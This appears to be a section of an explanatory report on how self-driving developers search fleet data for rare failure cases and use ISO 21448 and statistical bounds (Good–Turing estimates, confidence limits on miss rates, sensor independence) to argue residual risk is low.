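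### What companies have published about their own practice

Waymo gives the most detailed account of a full cycle. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system called the Critic, which flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, tests the retrained system in simulation and uses the Critic to check the fix before release. In August 2026, Waymo added that automatic labellers categorise the data and that the Critic reviews millions of road miles a week, plus tens of billions in simulation.

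Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the driving system "grading its own homework". But according to the company's 2025 post, the driver, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model, so they may share weaknesses. If none of them recognises an unlit motorcycle, the Critic may not flag the car for driving close to it. Reports from riders and local communities, which Waymo also uses, are more independent.

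Waymo also reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. This is evidence about the safety of the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and driving decisions, so the contribution of data selection can't be determined from it. Neither post gives detection rates for individual slices.

Other companies describe similar searches for rare cases:

- Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, separates finding failures from fixing them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that adding data and computing power is too slow a way to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. They describe Meteor, an AI agent that does the work of a data scientist.
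- General Motors uses rare scenarios for assessing risk and creating tests as well as for improving its systems, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling*.
- Motional, a robotaxi developer, built a search system called Omnitag because hand-written rules became brittle as they accumulated and discarded information in the raw sensor data. It has also released more than 105 hours of unusual cases from its fleet, the nuReasoning dataset.

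Mileage is a poor measure of progress on rare slices. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts Tesla's collection at over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. That collection must contain many rare cases, but the mileage does not show how many of them Tesla found, labelled and fixed.

### ISO 21448 and hazards that nobody has listed

Developers use the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), to argue that a car is safe from hazards that can arise when none of its parts has broken. These include failures to perceive the surroundings correctly, and ISO notes that they matter especially for machine learning. The condition that sets off a failure is a "triggering condition". Darkness could be the triggering condition for a missed motorcycle, and the detector's weakness in the dark would be a "performance insufficiency".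 ISO notes that these insufficiencies can be known or unknown. A second edition of the standard reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

The SOTIF standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly. For unknown ones, they have to use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. The recommended methods include long-term fleet testing, and monitoring continues after release. But the standard provides no measure of how many hazardous scenarios exist, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

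Labelling can turn an unknown hazard into a known one. If reviewers notice that the detector misses people under umbrellas at dusk, engineers can add the scenario to their list, search for more examples, retrain the detector and test it. This reduces the risk from that scenario but doesn't show how many unknown hazards remain.

Inspecting a random sample of missed objects can help estimate how many misses come from conditions the team has not yet seen. Suppose reviewers sort 200 randomly sampled misses by condition, and 14 of the conditions appear only once. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, then gives a chance of about 14/200, or 7%, that the next miss comes from a new condition. Misses found by a targeted search would not give a reliable estimate, because the search favours conditions the team already knows.

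Labelled test data can also support a calculation of risk. Betschinske and colleagues describe how the standard converts an acceptable rate of events, $A$, into the distance a car must drive without one, $-\ln(0.05)/A$ at 95% confidence. For one event per million miles, that is about 3 million miles. The standard also lets developers split the rate into two parts that they can estimate separately:

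$$\text{misses per mile}=P(\text{miss}\mid\text{encounter})\times\text{encounters per mile}$$

Suppose the test with 60 motorcycles puts the miss rate below 4.9%, and a random sample of drives puts encounters below one per 100 night miles, each with 95% confidence. Multiplying these limits gives at most about one miss per 2,000 night miles, with at least 90% confidence. Showing that misses occur less than once per million night miles, with the same limit on encounters, would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Both estimates also have to describe the same kind of driving. If the 60 motorcycles came from lit city streets and the car will drive on unlit country roads, multiplying the estimates does not give a valid limit.

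Most misses do not cause a crash, so developers can multiply the miss rate by the chance that a miss leads to harm. If the car has several sensors, they may also account for the chance that another sensor detects the motorcycle. But they can multiply the sensors' miss rates together only if the failures are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of motorcycles in fog and their failures are independent, both will miss the same motorcycle 0.25% of the time. If the same dense patches of fog cause both sensors to fail, that figure could be as high as 5%.
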